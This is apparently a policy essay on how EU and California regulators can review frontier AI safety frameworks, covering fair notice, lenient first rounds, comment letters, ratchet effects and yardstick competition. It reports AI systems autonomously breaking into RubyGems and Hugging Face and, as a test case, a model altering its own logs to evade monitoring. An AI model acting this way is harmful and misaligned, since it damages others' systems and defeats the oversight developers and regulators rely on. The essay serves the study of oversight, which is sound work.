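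The American principle of fair notice bars the government from penalising people under a standard they had no reasonable way of knowing. Under its 2001 guidance, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, considered whether a programme dwelt on offensive material or repeated it at length. In 2004 it decided that even a single swear word on television could be indecent, and it applied this stricter policy to programmes that Fox and ABC had broadcast before the change. The Supreme Court ruled 8 to 0 for the broadcasters, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*. It found that penalising them without fair notice of the change breached their constitutional right to due process, according to Willamette Law Online's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2012). The Court left the FCC free to change its policy for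 later broadcasts.

California's Attorney General is subject to the same constitutional limit. If the state published guidance accepting risk tiers without numbers, and a year later sought penalties from a developer for having used such tiers during that year, the developer would have a strong defence. That defence would be weak if the state had first announced that tiers must have numbers from the next annual review and had the legal power to require this.

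In EU law, the corresponding principle protects legitimate expectations. A company can rely on it if an EU authority has given it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances. The leading case concerns a Dutch dairy farmer named Mulder, who accepted an EU payment in 1979 to stop selling milk for five years. During that time, the EU introduced milk quotas based on how much each farmer had produced in a recent year. Mulder had produced nothing that year, so the authorities refused him a quota when he wanted to return. In 1988 the Court of Justice ruled in his favour, because the EU had encouraged him to stop and then disadvantaged him for stopping. But it also said that a farmer in his position could not expect the market rules to stay the same.

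The AI Office can therefore raise its requirements for everyone, but it would have a weak case for fining a signatory for the good-faith year based on the signatory's own honest account of its gaps. The signatory could cite the promise not to "reproach" signatories. That promise would hardly help it defend its conduct after 2 August 2026, when full enforcement begins according to the same answer. Cases late in the first year are harder. A company that still lacked a safeguard in June 2026 might claim protection, and the Commission could reply that ten months after signing is no longer "immediately".

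A written reservation makes the regulator's position safer. For example, the SEC's *Corporation Finance Interpretations (CFIs)*, which covers some of its staff's legal interpretations, states briefly that the agency "has neither approved nor disapproved these interpretations" and that they are not binding. A company would struggle to base a legitimate expectation on an assurance with such a warning, because the assurance is conditional.

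A reservation does less to provide fair notice. A company that receives one knows that the standard may change, but not what the new standard will be, and a regulator that wants to impose penalties still has to announce the new requirement first. Reservations can also be too broad to help anyone. If officials write in every letter that they have approved nothing, a company can't tell which sections they examined and found adequate and which they never read. A better letter would list the sections officials had examined, the methods they were accepting for now, and the date of their next review.

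### Why leniency might help

The strongest reason for a lenient first round is that companies may admit more. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, SaferAI founder Siméon Campos (2025) described how Anthropic had narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models earlier that year, ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The standard no longer covered insiders who might steal the model weights. Anthropic said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos thought this might be part of the truth, but that Anthropic had probably also realised it was not ready. He preferred a changed commitment to a broken one, but disliked the explanation.

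If he is right, a regulator reading the new policy would conclude that Anthropic was less concerned about insiders, and would miss the more useful fact that protecting against them had proved too hard to finish in time. If a company could say "we are not ready, and expect to be by March" without risking a fine, it would have less reason to rewrite its promise. Other companies probably have the same difficulty, and a regulator that heard about it from several of them could set a realistic date for all.

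Some measures also take time however willing a company is, and the Commission gave cybersecurity as an example. Campos made a rough guess that companies would need to have fulfilled about 75 percent of the Code's commitments by mid-2026, and doubted that protection against insiders would be ready by then. Outside evaluators were not ready either, and the Commission's guidelines said it would take into account that their methods might be inconsistent at first. It would be unfair to penalise a developer because two evaluators had tested the same model differently.

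The regulator was not fully prepared either. Bertuzzi said in July 2025 that the Commission had spent almost a year looking for someone to run its AI safety unit. By the time it could impose fines, the AI Office had more ways to check what companies told it. Mätzler reports that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and has launched a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. In a strict first round, officials would have had to judge difficult technical documents before they had much of this help.

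Leniency may also keep companies in the Code, which they can leave at any time. Updates to the Code apply to them only if they agree. If early signatories had received public reprimands while Meta, which refused to sign, received none, others might have followed Meta. But a company that leaves still has the duties in Article 55 and can expect more questions, so the Commission didn't need to offer unlimited patience to make signing worthwhile.

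### What leniency allowed

The incidents of summer 2026 illustrate the case against leniency. In May, some of OpenAI's systems infiltrated RubyGems, a software package site. The site suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI said its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. It confirmed the incident in September, four months later. The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, so both incidents happened within the good-faith year.

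Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. However, the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines say the duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks, but they don't say plainly whether this includes an attack the model itself carries out on someone else. But Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes another case in which the company may have reported more than the Act required.

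So companies were not reliably candid during the lenient year, at least about the most important events. Euronews reported that even the documents OpenAI and Anthropic later volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. Nobody can say whether companies would have disclosed more in a strict year. The Commission could not have fined anyone before August 2026, so it gave up less by promising leniency than it seemed to. It would also be unfair to blame that promise for the break-ins, which happened because the companies had not contained their own tests.

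The incidents did expose a fault in the promise, which treated a missing safeguard on a very capable model the same way as an unfinished staff chart. Models also improved during the year, so a gap that was tolerable in August 2025 could be dangerous by the following summer. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents showed that current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

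The Commission changed its tone quickly once it had its powers. On 11 September, six weeks after the good-faith year ended, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and pointed out that the Commission could recall models, the strongest measure in the Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Its earlier patience evidently did not stop it from making this threat.

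Admitting gaps in safeguards makes models safer only if companies then repair them. Suppose ten companies each have one serious gap. Under a strict regulator, three admit it and repair it within three months, while the other seven hide it all year. Under a lenient regulator, eight admit it, but how long their gaps stay open depends on whether the regulator sets a deadline for repairs.

| Approach | Companies that admit the gap | Total months of open gaps in the year |
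|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3, repaired in 3 months | 3 × 3 + 7 × 12 = 93 |
| Lenient, no deadline, no repairs that year | 8 | 10 × 12 = 120 |
| Lenient, repairs due in 6 months | 8 | 8 × 6 + 2 × 12 = 72 |

The numbers are invented, and a real company might repair a gap it had not admitted. But the example shows why a regulator shouldn't judge a lenient round by how much companies disclose. With a six-month deadline, the lenient regulator does better than the strict one if at least five companies admit their gaps. If only four do, the total is 96 months, slightly worse than under the strict regulator.

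### Lenient about method, strict about risk

A regulator could instead accept unusual formats and immature methods in the first round, but not false statements, missing sections or severe risks without safeguards.

The rule about false statements is the easiest to defend. A regulator can't learn from a filing that misdescribes what the company did, and tolerating one would put honest companies at a disadvantage. SB 53 already bans most such statements, so California could apply this rule without a new law.

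The regulator also can't learn anything from a missing section. The Commission's year of patience with developers that had not published their training-data summaries achieved very little. But the regulator should accept a section where a company says it has no good method yet and explains what it has tried. Otherwise companies will fill the section with phrases copied from their competitors.

The dispute over the risk tiers missing from OpenAI's system cards shows how the rule would work. OpenAI had assessed cyber risk under its older policy, so a lenient regulator could treat the missing cyber tier as a formatting fault and ask for it in the next filing. OpenAI apparently had no comparable assessment for loss of control, so that would count as a missing section, and the regulator should ask for it at once.

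The proposal is weakest where being lenient about a company's method also means being lenient about the risk. An official who was lenient about how OpenAI had tested GPT-5.3-Codex for long-range autonomy would in effect have been lenient about the missing safeguards too. The regulator therefore needs a further condition that lets a company use an immature method to describe a risk, but not as its only reason for leaving out a safeguard. If the test is uncertain, the company keeps the safeguard until it has better evidence. Some harmless models will then have safeguards they don't need, which costs money and may make them less useful, but the company can remove those safeguards once a better test shows they are unnecessary.

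Officials also have to decide what counts as a severe risk without safeguards, which nobody has settled. They could start with the company's own tiers and refuse leniency for any model that has reached a tier without the safeguards the company listed for it. A company with high thresholds would escape this check, so the regulator also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's choices, such as a model having broken into someone else's systems.

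After such an incident, the AI Office could still accept an imperfect section on containment for six months, provided the company keeps its cybersecurity tests off the internet during that time. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might require restrictions on internet access until a company has addressed its safety problems. If a developer objects that some tests need a realistic network, the Office could allow a simulated one.

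It is less certain whether the Office could impose this condition on an unwilling company. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is built around products placed on the market. The Office can avoid that dispute if a company agrees to the condition in exchange for more time. If the company refuses, the Office will have to rely on its formal powers and find out whether a court accepts the Commission's view.

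## How can lessons from one round reach the next round's guidance?

A regulator that provisionally accepts a first filing has until the next one to work out what to ask for, but can easily run out of time. US bank regulators sent their letters about the second wind-down plans after the banks had already written the next plans, and the first official EU report on platform risks came out only weeks before the platforms' second round of documents. To avoid such delays, an AI regulator has to plan backwards from the next filing date.

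### One round from start to finish

Suppose five companies file Frameworks in January and must file again the following January. The regulator chooses to closely examine one topic, the risk of losing control of a model.

Officials begin with an intake check. They confirm that every required section is present and that the company has given a reason for each redaction, but they don't judge quality yet. Company D's Framework takes its definition of "loss of control" from another document, so officials ask for that document at once.

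In February they carry out a horizontal review, reading the same passage in all five filings side by side. Before they start, they write down two test incidents in which nobody is hurt. In the first, a model breaks into another company's server during a test, and staff shut the model down three hours later. In the second, a model alters its own activity logs so that the developer's monitoring misses what it did.

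| Company | "Loss of control" means that | Covers the break-in? | Covers the altered logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The model copies its weights outside the company | No | No |
| B | Staff can't shut the model down | No | No |
| C | The model enters a system without permission | Yes | No |
| D | The model escapes control and someone is killed or injured | No | No |
| E | The model departs materially from its developer's intentions | Unclear | Unclear |

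Only C's definition clearly covers the break-in, and none clearly covers the altered logs. Without the test incidents, officials might have picked C's wording as the best of the five and missed the gap it shares with the others. Because the definitions differ, the incident counts can't be compared either. If C reports four incidents and the rest report none, C looks the most dangerous, though it may only be counting more kinds of events.

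In March the regulator therefore asks all five companies whether each test incident would count under their definition, and how many of each kind they have had in the past year. A finds three break-ins that it had recorded as security events, and B finds two. C reports the same four as before, and D reports none. E asks whether guessing a password counts as a break-in, and the officials realize they need to word their question more precisely.

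Lawfare recommended something similar before the AI Office's powers began, arguing that requests to every signatory of the EU Code would expose gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office sent its August requests to only some providers, so it can't compare answers from every signatory.

In April officials compare the answers with evidence the companies didn't write, such as reports from employees, outside evaluators and the owners of systems a model entered. A web host has traced a break-in to D's model, so D's answer was wrong, perhaps because its staff never noticed the break-in. Without this comparison the review mostly measures how well companies write, though a regulator short of staff will be tempted to skip it.

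In May, the regulator sends each company a private letter that sets out the problems with its definition and asks for a reply within a month. D also has to account for the break-in within days. If D seems to have misled the regulator, officials should open a separate enforcement case, so that the other four companies don't have to wait for D's litigation to end before learning that their definitions are too narrow.

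In June the regulator publishes a summary of shared weaknesses without naming any company. It states that four of the five definitions don't clearly cover a break-in, that none clearly covers a model hiding its actions, and that two companies had recorded break-ins under another heading. Companies can see from these numbers that the gap is common, and they can't take the summary as approval because the regulator calls it a gap.

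The regulator publishes draft guidance in July for a month of public comment, and the final version in September. It asks that every definition cover at least both kinds of incident, and that companies count the two kinds separately. It doesn't adopt C's wording because that wording fails the second test. The old definitions remain acceptable until the following January, when filings must start to meet the guidance.

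In the first filing under the new guidance, companies should report their figures under both the old and the new definition. Otherwise, if B's count rises from zero to nine, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from the new definition and how much from changes in its models.

Real filings are less orderly because developers under the EU Code reassess their Frameworks on their own yearly schedules. The AI Office would have to choose a cut-off date and read whatever version was current. Reviewing one topic a year is also too slow, so the Office would probably need to run several reviews at once. Officials would have to raise a dangerous gap with the company as soon as they found it, without waiting for new guidance.

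### What other companies learn from published comments

The SEC, the US securities regulator, has run a version of this cycle for two decades. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, its staff must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. If a disclosure seems incomplete or unclear, they send the company a comment letter with questions and usually ask for a reply within ten business days. The company may defend what it wrote, correct the filing or promise to change the next one. The exchange continues until the staff have no more comments.

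The SEC then publishes its letters and the company's replies, at least 20 business days after the review ends. The delay lets both sides argue in private first. Once the letters and replies are public, other companies can see which disclosures the staff questioned and which answers satisfied them. A company can ask the SEC to keep sensitive parts of a reply confidential.

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Tucker studied how SEC letters about the risk sections of company filings affected companies that had received no letter. These companies changed their own risk sections more the following year if the SEC had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

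The finding suggests that a regulator with few staff can influence many filings by commenting on a few prominent ones. For frontier AI, that would mean starting with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Frameworks others are most likely to copy. But companies may change their filings without improving disclosure, for example by copying the sentence that ended a rival's correspondence with the SEC. The SEC may also comment on a subject just when the whole industry is rewriting its text about it, which would explain part of the link.

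SEC staff also turn repeated comments into general advice. In September 2021 they published a sample letter about climate risk, with questions they might ask any company. One question was why the company had put fuller information in its social responsibility report than in its SEC filings. A California official could ask OpenAI a similar question about its two safety frameworks.

California could publish letters of this kind fairly easily because the Frameworks are public. The AI Office works mostly with confidential documents, but it could publish its questions without the answers. Other developers would still learn where to look for weaknesses in their own filings.

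### Revising the EU Code

The AI Office can apply lessons from one round by issuing guidance or proposing a new version of the Code. The European Commission says the Office will review the Code at least every two years and may propose a streamlined procedure for updates. Reasons for an update include new technology, changes in the risks and experience with applying the AI Act, which would include lessons from the filings.

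The Commission published the Code in July 2025, so the first review is due by July 2027. The original drafting took about nine months. If a revision began then and took as long, companies would receive the new text in spring 2028. By that time, a company that has to update a Model Report every six months could have filed five versions under the old text.

The AI Office will invite signatories to sign the updated Code, but they can decline. In its answers, the Commission leaves open whether a company that declines could keep relying on the old text. Companies can use the Code to show compliance only because the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it adequate, so those bodies could presumably decide that an outdated version is no longer adequate. Without a step like that, the companies that most need to improve would have the most reason to keep the version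 they signed.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter anticipated the problem of speed. In a statement included with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to present an updating procedure together with the Code. They wanted regular reviews, perhaps every two years, so that companies could plan for them, and thought these could be less thorough than the first drafting. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases", and continuous guidance on how to comply as circumstances change.

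The Commission has adopted the two-year interval and the possibility of guidance. Emergency updates would be hard to fit into a voluntary Code, because a change can't bind a company until the company agrees to it. Signatories could consent in advance to a narrow emergency procedure, but many would probably hesitate to accept terms they hadn't seen.

Guidance is therefore the more practical route for most lessons. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the safety chapter in line with it, so the Office could explain what a definition of loss of control has to cover without revising the Code. But guidance can only interpret existing duties. If the Office wanted companies to file an entirely new document, it would need a revised Code or a formal request under the AI Act.

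### California's yearly reports

SB 53 requires three state bodies to report every year from January 2027. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which gives them these tasks:

| State body | Subject of its report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents it has reviewed, anonymised and combined | Legislature and Governor |
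| Attorney General | Reports from developers' employees, anonymised and combined | Legislature and Governor |
| Department of Technology | Whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" | Legislature |

None of these bodies has to compare the Frameworks, even though the Legislature gave inconsistent reporting as a reason for passing SB 53 and found that the public needed "standardized, and objective reporting". The Department of Technology comes closest. It must assess recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes and could include the Frameworks in that assessment, but its recommendations concern who has to file, not what a filing should contain.

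The reports also change nothing by themselves. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators replaced that power with yearly advice from the Department, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's new office can make rules, so it could act on lessons from California's public Frameworks before California does.

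In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) advise California on putting SB 53 into practice. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench poor policies and waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They expect the first decisions to shape how California manages AI risk for years, especially those on which companies to cover, how detailed Frameworks should be and how to sort information about incidents.

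They also want California to build its capacity for independent evaluation and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. Several contributors have since changed jobs. One joined the Office of Emergency Services and another joined Anthropic, so their advice may carry weight with both government and AI companies.

They call the approach "trust but verify", but SB 53 relies more on trust, because it gives officials few ways to check what companies disclose. If the state doesn't read the Frameworks systematically, much of the evidence the law was supposed to generate will remain on company websites.

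State officials have reached a similar view of the law's limits. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on stronger rules, and the recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would have the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, require independent checks throughout a model's development and expand incident reporting.

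The Legislature would have to turn most of these proposals into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The first yearly reports are due that month, so legislators may start drafting before they have had time to study them. At little cost, they could also ask for a yearly comparison of the Frameworks, with a list of common weaknesses.

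### Trade secrets and security

Companies will object that a public account of their weaknesses could expose trade secrets or help attackers. CalMatters (2025) noted that companies commonly cite trade secrets to avoid sharing information about their models, and SB 53 lets them redact published documents to protect those secrets. The state's incident report also won't identify the models involved.

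Publishing only a summary of shared weaknesses avoids most of the confidentiality problem. For example, the finding that four of five definitions omit break-ins doesn't reveal how any company trains its models. Some findings would be dangerous to publish even without company names, such as a finding that most developers couldn't detect the theft of their model weights. The regulator could send such a finding to the companies privately, publish only the new requirement, and release the finding once the companies had fixed the problem.

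Anonymity is harder to maintain when there are so few companies. If the Office of Emergency Services reviews three incidents in a year and newspapers have covered two of them, readers will guess which companies were involved. Officials might respond by making the report too vague for developers to learn from. A better rule would be to withhold the company's identity but still state the cause, such as "a test environment had an unintended connection to the internet," which is useful to any developer.

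Somebody also has to check that companies don't redact too much. SB 53 makes them explain each redaction and keep the original, but it doesn't assign anyone to read the original. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length Anthropic's proposal that independent evaluators see its own equivalent documents in full and publish a review, including whether the redactions were appropriate and how much they mattered. Such a review would let outsiders know that a redaction hides something important without telling them what it is.

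### Too few people to read the filings

The chairs of the EU Code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They also worried that constant urgent deadlines left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier, and suggested a separate foresight unit. A review cycle needs similar protection from urgent work, because officials tend to put off comparing old filings when an incident occurs.

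A small team can manage a horizontal review of a few topics even if it can't study every report in depth. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming it would cover 5 to 15 companies. If an official needs half a day to examine one topic in one Framework, examining that topic in all 15 would take less than two weeks. Reading everything would take much longer. If each of the 15 companies had three models and updated each model's report twice a year, the Office would receive 90 Model Reports a year. At four person-weeks each, they would occupy about eight officials full time.

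That calculation fails if the number of models grows. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models. They had just written the duties for the companies that build those models, so their warning isn't a plea for lighter regulation. A regulator that receives hundreds of filings from companies well behind the frontier will have less time for the few that matter most.

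California is trying to develop expertise outside the government. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent checks. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who audits compliance with state AI law must be registered, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that registered auditors may not take on a client if a financial or business interest would impair their independence.

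SB 813 gave California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as verifiers. Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) moved that deadline to 1 May 2027 and told the agency to complete the first of its duties under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027. Even on the faster schedule, verifiers will come too late for the first two rounds of SB 53 filings.

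The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that companies don't have to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to operate in California. Companies confident of a good result will probably volunteer first, so the early audits may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

Earlier drafts went further and would have set up a state commission to publish a minimum standard and an advanced one, and to review them at least once a year. Legislators dropped the commission and its standards on 24 August, and BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the change in a letter. The change removed a planned body whose job would have been to update requirements based on experience.

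Two requirements in SB 813 could partly replace it. Each verifier must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, starting at least twelve months after the state designates it. Officials could compare these summaries, as they would the Frameworks, and notice if every verifier had adopted the same weak test. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. Engineers may be more willing to discuss a failed method there than in a public filing, although their employers stand to gain from standards they already meet.

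Outside checks can be expensive, and their independence is hard to secure. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. Few regulators could pay for many such investigations. OpenAI provided the access free, and METR used a model from the same family as those that had carried out the attack. This doesn't show that the findings were wrong, but a verifier that relies on the company's goodwill can't easily insist on more work. SB 813 lets the company under review pay the verifier at market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result.

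It also matters who sets the standard that verifiers apply. Newsom's order asked for advice on having Frameworks checked against standards that a verifier considered adequate. Verifiers would then choose how demanding to be while competing for clients, and a lenient one might win more business. The November recommendations are safer on this point because the state would set the baseline.

### The burden on companies

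Companies complain that they already report too much to too many authorities. BSA called a special California scheme for verifiers premature, and Xinhua reports that BSA was concerned the two laws would fragment regulation while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, so the industry isn't united.

BSA's argument is stronger against fixed technical standards than against a review cycle, because if standards are immature, a regulator has more reason to compare what companies do and revise its expectations often. The complaint about duplication is harder to dismiss. A developer may have to describe the same incident to the AI Office and three states, under different definitions and deadlines, and its safety staff will do much of that work.

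SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing reports and audits that satisfy its requirements, as far as practicable. Regulators could do the same in the review cycle by accepting an answer written for the AI Office if it covers the same question. They can also limit what they ask, since two precise questions to every company will often produce more useful evidence than another general section in the Framework. Officials can drop a question once they stop learning anything new from the answers.

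Regulators can do much of the comparison without new reporting. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluator METR, compares how twelve companies' published policies treat the same subjects. A regulator could start from such a document, as long as it did not assume that common elements are adequate.

### A public list of safety choices

The five definitions in the invented example differ partly because the companies chose to worry about different things. More testing wouldn't settle which is right. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public taxonomy, a structured list of the points in a model's development that require such a choice. Companies would place their decisions in the list and explain the principles behind them. The Office wouldn't prescribe the answers, but it could see which companies had chosen alike and ask the outliers why they chose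 differently.

She gives three recent examples. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's abilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, and OpenAI counted the refusal as if the model had completed the task. That choice risks overstating the model's abilities in order to avoid missing one. OpenAI also released Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and relied mainly on the model's underlying alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. Anthropic didn't give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

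Martino Lena thinks all of these decisions may be defensible, but she is concerned that a general duty to justify risk criteria doesn't cover them. The treatment of refusals shows why this matters when comparing models. Suppose two models each complete 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuse 50 and fail 30. A company that counts refusals as successes reports 70 percent, and one that counts them as failures reports 20 percent. An official who compared only the percentages would think the models were very different.

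The taxonomy could itself cause lock-in if companies explained only the choices it lists. They might also answer with standard phrases, as many already do in their Frameworks. The Office could reduce the first problem by adding an open question about important choices the list omits, and by updating the list after each horizontal review. It could reduce the second by asking what the company would have reported had it chosen differently, which is hard to answer with a stock phrase.

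Martino Lena wants the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code, but the Office needn't wait to try it. As she points out, her three examples come from public documents, so officials could draft a first version themselves. They could test it by asking every developer how it counts refusals.

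## How can requirements rise without discouraging candour?

If a developer tells the AI Office in detail how it counts a model's refusals, the Office may like the method and require it in next year's guidance. A developer that expects this has a reason to describe its method vaguely, or not to look for a better one. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

### Why good work can bring a penalty

The idea comes from studies of centrally planned economies, where officials set a factory's next target partly from its latest output. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, called this practice "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A manager who beats the target gets a bonus now but a harder target later, and so can benefit from holding back output.

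Weitzman assumed that the factory knew in advance how its targets would change. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole thought it more realistic to assume that planners don't commit to future terms and revise them as they learn (*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, 1983; journal version 1985). In their model, a productive firm can gain by passing as an unproductive one, because the planner then offers it easier terms. To get the firm to reveal that it is productive, the planner may have to pay more for output in the first period than would otherwise make sense.

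AI regulators are in much the same position, since an official can't promise that later officials or legislatures will ignore what a filing revealed. They should therefore expect to give something up in return for candour.

*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment that modelled an employer and a worker. Competition in the labour market nearly eliminated them. AI developers lack this protection because they can't take a filing to a rival regulator that offers better terms.

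### A model with invented numbers

A small model illustrates how the effect works. A company chooses q, the thoroughness of its safety work. Each unit of thoroughness brings a benefit b, such as fewer accidents and more trust from customers. The total cost is q²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. The company adds units until the next one costs as much as it brings in, which happens at q = b. If b is 10, the company chooses q = 10.

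Now suppose the regulator sets the company's next floor at a share a of its current thoroughness, q. Each unit of floor costs the company k one round later, so the company multiplies that cost by a discount factor d. It then maximises bq − q²/2 − dakq and chooses q = b − dak. With a = 0.8, k = 5 and d = 0.9, thoroughness falls from 10 to 6.4. The next floor is therefore 5.12, not the 8 the regulator might have expected.

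The cost k applies even to a company that already does more than the floor, because once a practice is compulsory, the company can't drop it if it proves useless and faces penalties if its staff fail to follow it. If those worries are small, so is the ratchet effect. The model treats doing less and disclosing less as the same thing. In practice, a company might do 10 and write down 6.4, which is safer than doing only 6.4 but just as bad for a regulator trying to learn.

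Delaying the higher floor by one round helps only a little. The company then discounts the floor twice, but still chooses a q of only 6.76. A reward works better in the model, because an extra benefit of 3.6 per unit brings q back to 10. A real regulator might reward a company whose filings have proved accurate by questioning it less often.

Some companies may even want their good practices to become compulsory, because compliance would cost their rivals more. A leading developer with that motive would disclose more than the model predicts, but it would also have a reason to exaggerate how well its method works.

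### Judging a company by the others

The regulator can weaken the link between a company's filing and its floor. If the floor follows the average of five companies' filings, each filing moves it only a fifth as much as it would alone. If a company's floor follows only the other four companies' filings, its own filing has no effect on it.

| What the next floor follows | Thoroughness chosen | Next floor, at 80% |
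|---|---|---|
| The company's own filing | 6.4 | 5.12 |
| The average of all five | 9.28 | 7.42 |
| The average of the other four | 10 | 8 |

The last rule is a form of yardstick competition, which *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed for regulated monopolies. The price a monopoly receives depends on the costs of identical firms elsewhere, so the monopoly keeps whatever it saves. Shleifer compared this to how Medicare pays American hospitals based on a patient's diagnosis. Hospitals got around that scheme by recording more serious diagnoses, and AI developers could similarly record an escape attempt as an ordinary software fault.

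Frontier developers also differ from one another. One may sell mainly to programmers and another to the public, and their models may differ in what they can do. Shleifer's scheme can allow for differences that a regulator observes, but a regulator with five filings has little data to estimate how much each difference should count.

A floor based only on the other companies' scores also gives the strongest company the lowest floor. The five companies used earlier to show the danger of a pass mark at the median scored 80, 70, 50, 40 and 30. If each company's floor is 80 percent of the others' average, the strongest gets a floor of 38 and the weakest a floor of 48. The weakest company would probably challenge this in court. A common floor based on everyone's average is easier to defend and, with five companies, reduces thoroughness only slightly. With only two companies, q would fall to 8.2.

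Collusion is a bigger problem with so few companies. If all five hold back together, the model gives 6.4 under every rule in the table, because as a group they still bear the burden of the higher floor. Each company gains 4.15 points by holding back together rather than acting separately if the floor follows the common average, and 6.48 if it follows only the others. The short-term gain from abandoning the collusion rises by the same amounts, so the model doesn't show which rule is safer.

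Potters, Rockenbach and colleagues (2003), in *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, tested a similar choice on students. Each student ran a firm, paired with one other firm for 50 rounds, and chose its costs. In 16 pairs, each firm's price was capped at the other firm's cost. In 13 pairs, both firms' prices were capped at the average of the two costs. In theory, the first cap should have produced 100 percent of the best possible result for society and the second 91 percent, but they produced 76 and 88 percent. Pairs under the first cap colluded perfectly in an average of 27 of the 50 rounds, compared with 11 for pairs under the second.

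Developers could collude without meeting in secret, because they file repeatedly and can read one another's published Frameworks to see whether the others are still promising as little as before. Coordinating would be harder for five to fifteen developers than for two, though, and students setting prices for small sums of money differ greatly from lawyers drafting a Framework.

*Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) models two identical firms and finds that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth. Competition authorities use the same idea by offering immunity to the first cartel member to confess. An AI regulator could give the first company to report a weakness that the others share extra time to fix it. It could also base part of its minimum requirements on academic research, so that developers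 can't keep that part low by writing vaguer filings.

### Following the best product

Japan has applied a bolder rule to energy efficiency since 1999. Under its Top Runner programme, officials find the most efficient product of each type on the market, allow for likely technical progress, and set a target for every manufacturer to meet, usually in three to ten years. A manufacturer complies if the average efficiency of the products it ships reaches the target, so it can still sell some less efficient models. The government relies mostly on advice and bad publicity to deal with companies that miss the target.

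According to Japan's economy ministry, air conditioners became 67.8 percent more efficient between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the 66.1 percent it had expected. Refrigerators improved by 55.2 percent between 1998 and 2004, far more than the expected 30.5 percent. Nobody knows how much of this improvement would have happened without the targets. The wide margin for refrigerators may also mean that their target was easy, and manufacturers took part in the committees that set the targets.

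The programme's rules for cars had a worse side effect. Heavier cars had easier fuel-economy targets, and the economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that carmakers made about a tenth of vehicles heavier in response. An AI law with lighter duties for some class of model would give developers a similar reason to design models to fit that class.

Top Runner can make a manufacturer's best product the target for everyone, which could encourage companies to hide good work. Manufacturers still had good reason to sell efficient products, because buyers save on electricity and anyone can measure a refrigerator's consumption. A better test for loss of control does less to attract customers, and an AI company can keep it secret. An AI version of Top Runner would therefore need to provide some of the reward that manufacturers in Japan get from the market.

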